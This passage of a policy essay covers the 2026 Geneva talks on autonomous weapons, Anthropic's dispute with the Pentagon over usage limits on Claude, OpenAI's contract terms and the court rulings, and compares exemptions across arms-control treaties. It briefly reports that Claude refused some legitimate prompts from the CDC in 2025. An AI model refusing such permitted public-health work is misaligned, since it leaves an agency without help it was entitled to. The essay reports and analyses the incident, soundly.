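Austria took the opposite view, warning that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria were among the countries that had endorsed Brazil's statement. Britain was more cautious and asked for a way forward that could win broad support and preserve the September consensus. France had accepted the September text but had reminded delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. China called for a mutually acceptable mandate but did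 not say what it should contain.

The United States had been willing to discuss prohibitions in September, but in November it and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks ended in a compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes two accounts of the outcome. The Swiss broadcaster reported that diplomats had failed to agree on negotiating a binding ban, although nearly 100 countries wanted one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons.

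The group's new mandate runs for two years, with sessions in 2027. It allows the group to draft rules rather than only formulate "elements", but does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. A government can therefore take part in the drafting throughout and then insist that the result be a political declaration. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator.

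The mandate's wording could also make the technical argument harder, because delegates in 2027 will have to draft without knowing whether they are writing a treaty or a declaration. Cautious governments therefore have reason to resist precise language in case the text becomes binding.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main reason to keep the talks in the CCW is that it includes the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, China, India and Türkiye all chose not to block the September report, which includes a definition based on capability and a statement that people must exercise judgement over these weapons. A treaty written without these states could have stronger wording but would bind mostly governments that already agree with it.

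A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the Geneva talks may also have less effect on countries that refuse to join than the mine treaty had. Campaigners can photograph a mine and identify its maker, but they cannot easily tell from a drone's wreckage whether the drone or an operator chose the target, because the same drone may allow either. Public pressure on a country outside the treaty would be weaker if nobody could show that it had used an autonomous weapon.

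The American reversal on blinding lasers in 1995 is a weak reason for patience, because the Pentagon barely wanted those weapons. Russia sees large advantages in autonomous weapons, and the United States has been trying to adopt military AI faster, so neither government has a similar reason to change its mind.

The strongest argument for leaving the Geneva talks concerns the wording of the rules. A few governments forced the removal of provisions that most speakers supported from the September text, and the same consensus rule applies to the next one. A conference that could vote might restore the provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and could at least decide openly whether to ban targeting people. Observers there could also describe what particular armies had done.

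Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may include two-thirds of the CCW's members. If CCW members made up the same share of the 98 states in November as of the 76 in September, about 90 of them were members, slightly more than the 86 needed. Supporters also need a government prepared to do what Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions when they moved negotiations out of the CCW. Each led a group of governments, paid for meetings and accepted the anger of allies.

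Speed is another argument for moving the talks out of the CCW. The process Canada led produced a mine treaty eleven months after its first meeting in Ottawa, and the one Norway led agreed a cluster munitions treaty in fifteen months. The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing a treaty on them.

Supporters seem better off staying for the two-year mandate while preparing a text and a venue outside the CCW. They give up little by attending the drafting sessions, and the September text gives them something concrete to improve. With an alternative ready, governments that prefer a binding rule could refuse a weak compromise without being left with nothing. Without one, they would enter the final week of the new mandate in the same position as Switzerland and Norway in September, objecting to each cut and then accepting it.

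## Limits written into contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon

While governments in Geneva argued over rules for autonomous weapons, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, was trying to write a limit on them into a Pentagon contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could do so.

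### What the first agreements allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

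Customers also had to accept a usage policy that banned certain uses of the model. The Pentagon's policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These two limits were only promises. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the scoring could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had broken the policy, the company would probably not have known.

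The Pentagon had a practical reason to want models without automatic refusals. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the court found no sign of malicious intent. A similar refusal during a military operation could be much more serious.

### How the talks broke down

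In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. According to Human Rights Watch, the memo also apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement over weapons. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued the memo as its AI strategy. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.

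Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email from 4 December to 4 March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

Anthropic also seems to have offered exceptions to its limits. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to have an exception approved. The court described this as an offer to permit exceptions, while Michael described it as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Both descriptions are fair, because exceptions on request make a ban more flexible but also require an officer in an emergency to call a supplier. A flat ban would have interfered less with the chain of command, because the Pentagon would have known in advance that it needed another tool.

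Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

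Amodei published that statement on 26 February and refused the demand. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their military work.

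The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted an operational approval role, had used the press against the Pentagon and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Yet on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

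The complaint about the operation concerned a remark by an Anthropic executive to a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

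### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published some of the clauses the next day and added to them on 2 March. The company said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It therefore shared both of Anthropic's limits in principle, but the wording differed.

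| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | What OpenAI's terms leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes" | Any use that neither the law nor another clause forbids |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, at current reliability | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
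| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unintended collection |
| Other decisions | No separate limit | No taking over high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves |
| Technical safeguards | None in Claude Gov that could block a use | Models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls | Harmful uses that the filters miss |

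OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where an existing rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that no rule requires human control over a particular weapon and that the contract therefore does not restrict it. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because an officer's review of a target list might be enough to show that the model was not acting alone. The clause may exclude very little that the Pentagon had not already ruled out.

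The contract also cites the directive's requirement to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before deployment, and gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI says that its agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes will not loosen it. That is plausible for the testing requirement, but the clause on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date, and the Pentagon could read that as whatever policy is in force. The difference could matter once the Pentagon issues its new version of the directive.

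The surveillance wording improved in two days. The clause published on 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which allowed monitoring under some constraint. Amodei had warned on 26 February that the government could lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The wording added on 2 March covers "commercially acquired" personal information. The overlap suggests that OpenAI or the Pentagon was responding to Amodei's point, though others may have raised it too. The new text still bars only intentional surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so any argument about a breach will be about intent, as with incidental blinding in the laser protocol.

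OpenAI's technical safeguards go further than Anthropic's did. The Pentagon does not get a copy of the model to install on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI runs and updates filters, which it says will let it check that nobody crosses the red lines, and its security-cleared staff work with the government. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is a good argument for a weapon that must work after losing its radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Running models only in the cloud therefore makes fully autonomous weapons harder to build but does not prevent them.

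Less is publicly known about the other suppliers. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic was the last of the group not supplying the new internal network. Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025) reports that GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was authorised for sensitive but unclassified information. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to use xAI's Grok on classified networks as well. Since Hegseth's memo covers every AI contract, both companies have probably accepted "any lawful use", but the memo does not show whether they negotiated extra clauses as OpenAI did.

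### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under it.

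The California court, which dealt with section 3252, blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, had not let it respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open contract dispute. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. The judge answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

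The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage military procurement during "an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that this made no difference, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely.

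The two rulings are compatible on the law, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. They differ more over why the Pentagon acted. The California court attributed the Pentagon's action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The appeals court's explanation fits the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. But it explains less well why Michael's memo lists the company's behaviour in the press among its reasons, or why Hegseth posted about Anthropic's "arrogance". The refusal probably started the confrontation, and the publicity probably made the penalty harsher.

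Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning applies to OpenAI's contract. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights". OpenAI keeps full control over its filters, can update them and says it will use them to enforce its red lines. If motive is irrelevant, as the majority held, a future secretary could describe this control as a power to deny the Pentagon use of the product. The control makes OpenAI's limits easier to enforce, but it might also expose the company to the penalty that Anthropic received.

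On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

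### Who should decide what the armed forces do with AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The argument behind the accusation is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, but neither can vote out a company's board. If each supplier wrote its own rules, the same attack might be permitted with one model and prohibited with another, and a company could change its rules at any time. A commander who relies on a tool also needs to know that it will work in every lawful operation.

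Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei argued that current models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence and offered joint research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer. Anthropic's position is an ordinary one for a manufacturer that knows its product's faults, and it gives the company no say over how the armed forces use anything else.

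Anthropic's argument is unusual in the history of weapons rules because the company was telling a large customer that its own product was not good enough. The maker of the M85 bomblet, by contrast, had claimed far fewer duds than researchers found in Lebanon. A company has little commercial reason to say falsely that its product falls short, which makes Anthropic's warning more credible. Amodei's statement would be more persuasive with numbers, but it gives no failure rate and describes no test, so outsiders cannot judge how far the models fall short or what result would satisfy the company.

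The case for the surveillance limit depends on values, not reliability. Amodei argued that mass surveillance conflicts with democracy and that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He may be right about the law, but the Pentagon can reply that updating it is Congress's job. Anthropic's best response is that a supplier may decline legal work it considers wrong, as long as the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon was able to do so, and signed with OpenAI within a day of Amodei's refusal.

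Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another company. The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it. The majority replied that contractors used Claude too, and that checking every use would be slow and uncertain. This concern is reasonable for products that contain Claude, but the California court noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors and that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem.

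### What the contract talks lacked

Nobody outside the two organisations saw a draft. The public knows about the emails and the proposed exceptions mainly because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its records. As a result, people describe the same limit differently. The court order calls it a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei describes weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, refers to operations "without a human-enabled off switch". A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to stop it, would satisfy Coons's version, but it is unclear whether it would satisfy Amodei's. The Geneva talks dealt with such questions at length.

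OpenAI did better by publishing some of its clauses, and the quick change to the surveillance wording shows how useful publication can be. But the company chose which clauses to release, and readers cannot check whether unpublished clauses qualify the published ones.

The talks also had no equivalent of the dud counts in Lebanon or the Red Cross study of mines. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each Claude model before deployment, and Anthropic runs its own tests, so both sides probably had relevant results. Neither side gave its results to an independent laboratory to settle whether the models could handle targeting.

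Retired officers and campaign groups got involved only in court, after the talks had failed. The Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and the American Civil Liberties Union together with the Center for Democracy and Technology. It lists one brief supporting the government. The court rejected a late brief from the Human Flag Association. Those who filed briefs could comment on the designation but could not propose wording for the contract.

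No other government took part either, and the limits reflect this. Both companies' surveillance clauses protect only Americans, and Anthropic's policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. A French or Brazilian delegation would have objected. A contract also doesn't restrict any other country's armed forces, so the Pentagon had no assurance that a rival would accept the same limit. This was one of Lithuania's complaints about the cluster munitions treaty, and it applies much more strongly to a contract.

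The Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Most of these companies sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI expects the group to become an important forum on privacy and national security. The announcement does not mention a role for campaigners, independent scientists or allied governments.

Monitoring depends on those companies too. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's staff may see more, but they hold security clearances and could not publish evidence of misuse as Landmine Monitor does for mines. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would lose the revenue, and under the September ruling it would have to consider whether the Pentagon might designate it a supply-chain risk.

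## What the cases share and where they differ

The contract talks between AI companies and the Pentagon involved less partnership than most of the other cases. The table compares them with the other six. Its last row adds the CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons (weapons that set fire to things or burn people), an older rule that campaigners did little to shape.

| Case and forum | Partnership | Main exemptions sought | What survived | Who held the exempted weapons | State in December 2026 |
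|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers: CCW protocol, 1995 | Joint evidence | Incidental blinding; lasers aimed at optics; eyes behind optics | All three | Most armies, as range-finders and target designators | In force; no army is known to field a purpose-built blinding laser |
| Anti-personnel mines: treaty outside the CCW, 1997 | Joint evidence, some drafting, later monitoring | Anti-handling devices; training stocks; Korea; American mixed mine systems | Anti-handling devices; training stocks | European armies, among others | Five members have left; Ukraine claims to have suspended it |
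| Cluster munitions: treaty outside the CCW, 2008 | Joint evidence, access, later monitoring | Self-destructing bomblets; target-seeking shells; air defence; joint operations; a transition period | Target-seeking shells; air defence; joint operations | Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom | Lithuania has left |
| Explosive weapons in towns: declaration, 2022 | Open consultation | Freedom to judge each use | Wide discretion | Every army | 90 endorsements by late 2025 |
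| Military AI: US directive, 2023, and summit texts | None on the directive | Four groups of weapons that skip senior review | All four, plus a waiver | The United States | Directive awaiting revision; 45 states back the latest summit text |
| Autonomous weapons: CCW talks since 2014 | Consultation, restricted access | Weapons sent at target groups a person has chosen; training stocks | Weapons sent at chosen target groups | States with self-guiding missiles | Two-year drafting mandate; legal status undecided |
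| AI contracts: Pentagon and suppliers | None beyond the two parties | "All lawful uses" | With OpenAI, whatever no law or clause forbids | The Pentagon, as customer | OpenAI has a contract; Anthropic wants its case reheard |
| Incendiary weapons: CCW protocol, 1980 | Little | Munitions that burn incidentally; ground-launched weapons | Both, the latter under looser rules | Armies with smoke and illuminating shells | In force and unamended |

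### The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons

Protocol III of the CCW covers weapons "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" (quoted in Ibbotson and Shang, 2025). It leaves out munitions that burn things incidentally, such as flares, tracer rounds and smoke shells. The best-known example is white phosphorus, which catches fire in air and whose burning fragments cause the same wounds whatever the shell was for. Armies fire it mainly to make smoke or light, and Ibbotson and Shang conclude that this purpose puts it outside the definition.

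According to Human Rights Watch's *Myths and Realities About Incendiary Weapons* (2018), the drafters of the protocol on incendiary weapons were thinking of napalm dropped from aircraft, the weapon that troubled people most in the 1970s. A definition based on what a weapon is designed to do covers napalm well enough. The protocol also forbids dropping incendiary weapons from the air on places where civilians are concentrated. Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) points out that the rule for weapons fired from the ground has several caveats, so an army faces looser limits if it uses a gun instead of an aircraft.

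Some people objected to the human cost of weapons in the 1970s, but Erickson writes in *Changing History* that humanitarian arms control in that decade failed to overcome opposition within and between states. Article 36's *Challenging incendiary weapons* describes how the public recoiled from these weapons but governments kept them formally acceptable "at the urging of militarized states".

Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections* (2011) proposed defining incendiary weapons by their effects. It also warned that the exclusion for incidental burning could cover munitions that burn a great deal. The weakness of an effects test is that many ordinary explosives start fires, so negotiators would have to decide how much burning is too much. But negotiators faced similar problems when defining blindness and cluster munitions, and they settled on numerical limits.

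The CCW has not taken up the proposal. Article 36's *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians* reports that the United States attached a reservation that weakened the protocol further, and that 17 member states recorded their concern. Russia and Cuba refused to allow even an agenda item on how the protocol was working. Norwegian People's Aid (2024) describes a roundtable where experts were still discussing the limits of the definition 44 years after its adoption.

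### Five explanations for why exemptions survive

Exemptions might survive because states in the negotiations own the exempted weapon, because the banned weapon has little military value, because no independent field data contradict the claim that the exempted weapon is safe, because objectors hold a veto, or because soldiers fear prosecution. In the next table, "fits" means exemptions survived where the condition held, or failed where it did not. "Mixed" means some exemptions in the same case survived and others failed.

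| Case | Ownership | Low military value | No contrary field data | Veto | Fear of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Fits |
| Anti-personnel mines | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Does not fit |
| Cluster munitions | Mixed | Does not fit | Fits | Mixed | Fits |
| Explosive weapons | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | No test |
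| Military AI | Fits | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Autonomous weapons | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No test |
| AI contracts | No test | No test | Fits | Fits | No test |
| Incendiary weapons | Fits | No test | No test | Fits | No test |

The weapons states own explain the exemptions they ask for better than the exemptions they get. Almost every exemption that survived protected a weapon that some state owned. Borrie writes that the British insisted on leaving air defence weapons out of the cluster munition treaty, apparently to protect their Starstreak missile. Australia's proposal to exempt mines that endangered only combatants failed partly because nobody believed such a mine existed. But owning a weapon did not guarantee an exemption. The Dublin conference banned M85 bomblets even though the United Kingdom, Norway and Austria all owned them, and the United States failed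 to get an exemption for its mines in Korea.

Military value has more influence on whether states accept a ban at all. The Pentagon had no requirement for blinding lasers. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons prohibits only weapons that could not be used lawfully, and no defence ministry says it wants those. By contrast, every army depends on explosive weapons, and the declaration on them bans none.

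Cluster munitions do not fit this pattern, because the states that gave them up were still using or buying them. British forces had used M85s in Iraq five years before the ban. Spain made an electronically fuzed cluster munition. Thomas Nash, who coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, told Borrie that Spain said late in the talks that giving it up was very costly. Armies disagreed about the value of mines, and the five governments that left the mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026 clearly thought it was high.

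Field data seem to have decided the exemption for self-destructing bomblets, which lost most of its support after the dud counts in Lebanon. Target-seeking shells, on which nobody had presented field data, escaped the ban. In the other cases, the explanation that field data decide the outcome does poorly. The Oslo conference refused the exemption for Korea although no casualty count contradicted the American claim. Campaigners had plenty of evidence about bombing in towns, but the text still left armies wide discretion. Delegates kept the acuity figure for lasers after a specialist explained why it was wrong. The explanation fits autonomous weapons and the AI contracts only because nobody produced independent data, so these cases barely test it.

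Mines and cluster munitions each went through both a consensus forum and a voting forum, so they are the nearest thing to an experiment. In 1996 the CCW kept the words "primarily designed" in its definition of an anti-personnel mine and allowed self-destructing mines. The Oslo conference rejected both in 1997. The Dublin conference banned the M85 cluster munition in 2008, while the CCW's 2011 draft would have spared the M85s that Israel used in Lebanon. Both times, the wording was much looser in the CCW, where one state could block the text.

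This is the strongest evidence for any of the five, but the forums that allowed voting also had different members, and the keenest defenders of the weapons had no vote there. The voting rule and the choice of participants probably worked together, and we cannot separate their effects using these cases.

Voting did not prevent exemptions either. States secured them for anti-handling devices, target-seeking shells and joint operations without having a veto, because they were ready to join and the majority valued their membership. In return for its requests on mines, the United States offered only its own signature.

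Fear of prosecution explains only a narrow kind of exemption, which shields people from prosecution rather than keeping weapons legal. Examples are the clauses on incidental blinding and on joint operations with allies. But governments had the same worry about working with allies who used mines, and the mine treaty has no joint-operations clause.

The United States may also have encouraged its allies' fears about joint operations. From mid-2007 its case against a cluster munition ban relied on technical improvements to bomblets, and as that argument weakened, American officials talked more about the danger to joint operations. Borrie cautiously reads American diplomatic cables as support for the view that Washington promoted the issue to slow its allies down. Britain's worry about criminal liability was still real, as campaigners accepted.

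### Did campaigners change what states wanted?

Many theories of international politics take a government's preferences as given and focus on its power to satisfy them. On that view, campaigners cannot change what states want. Several scholars studied the mine ban because it seemed to contradict this. Richard Price argued that the old taboo on chemical weapons made a ban on mines seem less outrageous, even when nobody mentioned the taboo. Margarita Petrova argued that governments had come to see mines and cluster munitions as outdated rather than necessary.

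Borrie gives the most detailed account of how such a change could happen. In 2003 most CCW members thought cluster munitions legitimate, and even people who wanted a ban saw no serious prospect of one. Few governments, including those that owned the weapons, knew what the duds did after a war. They had not examined the opinion they inherited from the 1970s. Deminers, UN staff and campaigners then showed them the same pattern of injuries in one country after another, so harm they had thought exceptional began to look normal. Perhaps 25 to 30 governments came to want a specific rule. By February 2007 the number was 46, and 107 adopted the treaty in May 2008.

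The negotiating procedure also affected which weapons were banned. The Oslo declaration assumed that at least some cluster munitions were unacceptable. The governments running the talks could have used technical criteria to separate acceptable cluster munitions from unacceptable ones. Instead, they defined the whole category as banned and required any government that wanted an exclusion to produce evidence for it, which most of those governments could not do.

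Campaigners had lobbied for this method in the autumn of 2007. Don MacKay, who led the talks on the definition, told Borrie that the lobbying had not significantly affected the choice. MacKay had a motive to say so, because governments running the talks were sensitive to the charge that they were too close to campaigners, but no document shows otherwise.

This may not have changed what states wanted. Some governments may have kept their private opinion of the M85 but found that they could no longer defend it in public without leaving the negotiations. This seems to be what happened in Britain. Officials had instructions to hold out on certain points, and the prime minister overruled them during the conference. Campaigners had lobbied Downing Street directly, around the time the governing party lost a by-election, and had offered it a chance to be seen to lead. Even so, Borrie declines to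 say exactly why the prime minister overruled his officials.

Campaigners exert influence partly by offering governments credit. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studies how support for both bans spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Glanville, in *The limits of rhetorical entrapment in a post-truth age*, argues that shame works badly on governments willing to deflect criticism with post-truth tactics, and that presenting compliance as an opportunity may work better. Lithuania fits neither mechanism well, because it accepted both the criticism and the loss of credit when it left the cluster munition treaty.

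Campaigners had the most influence before bargaining started, while governments were still making up their minds. In the last hours in Dublin they tried to get the third paragraph of Article 21 changed, but the conference president refused because Canada and the United Kingdom opposed it. Borrie concludes that campaigners have little leverage once a state knows what it wants. The same was true of the Geneva talks of September 2026, where many speakers regretted the cuts but could not prevent them.

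### The critics

The simplest objection is that campaigners pick weapons that armies were about to discard. Some CCW diplomats said this about mines at the time, and British officials reportedly attributed the mine treaty to luck, including the public emotion after the death of Princess Diana, who had campaigned against mines. There is some evidence that campaigns are selective. Charli Carpenter's research, cited by Borrie, suggests that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch act as gatekeepers who decide which weapons get a campaign. The Coalition itself began by asking for a moratorium, partly because some members feared that calling for a ban would damage its credibility with governments.

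The banned weapons did not look like easy targets beforehand. A 1995 collection of essays on mines, with contributions from diplomats, military lawyers, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, included no author who thought a complete ban feasible in the near term. States adopted one two years later. Experts can misjudge a weapon's value, so their pessimism does not prove that armies valued mines. The objection that the targets were easy is weaker for cluster munitions, because Norway gave up a large share of its artillery ammunition.

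Neil Cooper, a British scholar of the arms trade, objects that the two bans owed as much to changes in military technology and the arms trade as to campaigners, who succeeded because Western governments were already moving in the same direction. After the Cold War those governments fought wars that they justified on humanitarian grounds, and weapons that kept killing children after the fighting ended embarrassed them. Cooper and David Mutimer called the result "arms control from below within the logic of militarism from above". Cooper also argues that condemning a few crude weapons makes modern, precise ones look respectable, and that governments were loosening controls on trade in major weapons during the same years.

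The cluster munition treaty best supports this argument, because it exempts submunitions with sensors and electronics, which favours countries with advanced arms industries. Campaigners answered that these weapons do not have the same effects, but they did not base this on field evidence.

Cooper's argument is less convincing about what campaigners did next. Many of the same people and organisations went on to work on the arms trade and on the use of ordinary bombs and shells in towns, though these weapons are widely accepted. They would have had no reason to do so if their bans had made them content with all other weapons. The results were modest, and *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* notes that critics see the Arms Trade Treaty too as an accommodation, but this is evidence of campaigners' limited power rather than their approval.

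Cooper's emphasis on the political climate also fits recent events better than the more hopeful accounts. Garcia presents the mine and cluster munition bans as new rules made against the wishes of the most powerful states. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for supporters of such treaties, says the treaties now face "grave new threats" from geopolitics, more wars and disregard for the law. If the bans depended on European governments expecting to fight only wars of choice, we would expect withdrawals once that expectation ended. The withdrawals are harder to explain if campaigners changed what states wanted, since a lasting change should have survived a threat. However, most members have stayed, including several that border Russia or Ukraine, so the political climate is not the whole explanation either.

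The other worry is that a group that depends on a ministry for money may avoid conclusions the ministry dislikes. Ministries often paid for the research that campaigners used, including the M85 study. Borrie found that governments and campaigners influenced each other. From 2005 the Coalition saw Norway as a possible champion and worked to appear a credible partner, and its leading activists were very aware of what governments might think of its demands.

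In the case that can be checked, Norway's funding does not seem to have softened the result. Norway owned M85s, and its own laboratory's tests undermined the case for keeping them. The Coalition also moved from demanding a moratorium to demanding a ban as it worked more closely with Norway. But a ministry can also influence research by choosing the subject. Norway paid for a study of a bomblet it was prepared to give up, and nobody paid for a comparable study of the target-seeking shells.

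Norwegian soldiers and scientists argued for a ban in meetings with French, German and British counterparts, which campaigners could not do because those counterparts were often suspicious or dismissive of them. This makes it hard to say how much of the outcome was due to campaigners. Norway might never have learned how its bomblets performed if Norwegian People's Aid had not pressed for open testing in 2005 and 2006, but other armies might not have listened without the Norwegian army's figures.

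### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to test five explanations, particularly when the explanations overlap. In every CCW case, for example, objectors had a veto and owners of the exempted weapons took part in the negotiations, so those cases cannot show which of the two mattered. The entries marked "no test" reduce the evidence further. The judgement that an exemption "survived" also depends on how one counts, since the American delegation's requests on mines could be counted as one failed exemption or four.

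The cases are also unrepresentative. Researchers study mines and cluster munitions because the campaigns against them succeeded. A fair test would include campaigns that failed, such as the attempts to restrict cluster munitions in the 1970s, and weapons that no large organisation chose to campaign against. The incendiary protocol offers some comparison, but it is one case from a different period, so its loose definition may have more to do with the Cold War than with the absence of campaigners.

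The table also omits exemptions that never reached a written draft. A government may not ask for an exemption if it expects a refusal, and it does not need to propose one in writing if it has settled the matter informally. The table therefore undercounts both the weakest and the strongest requests.

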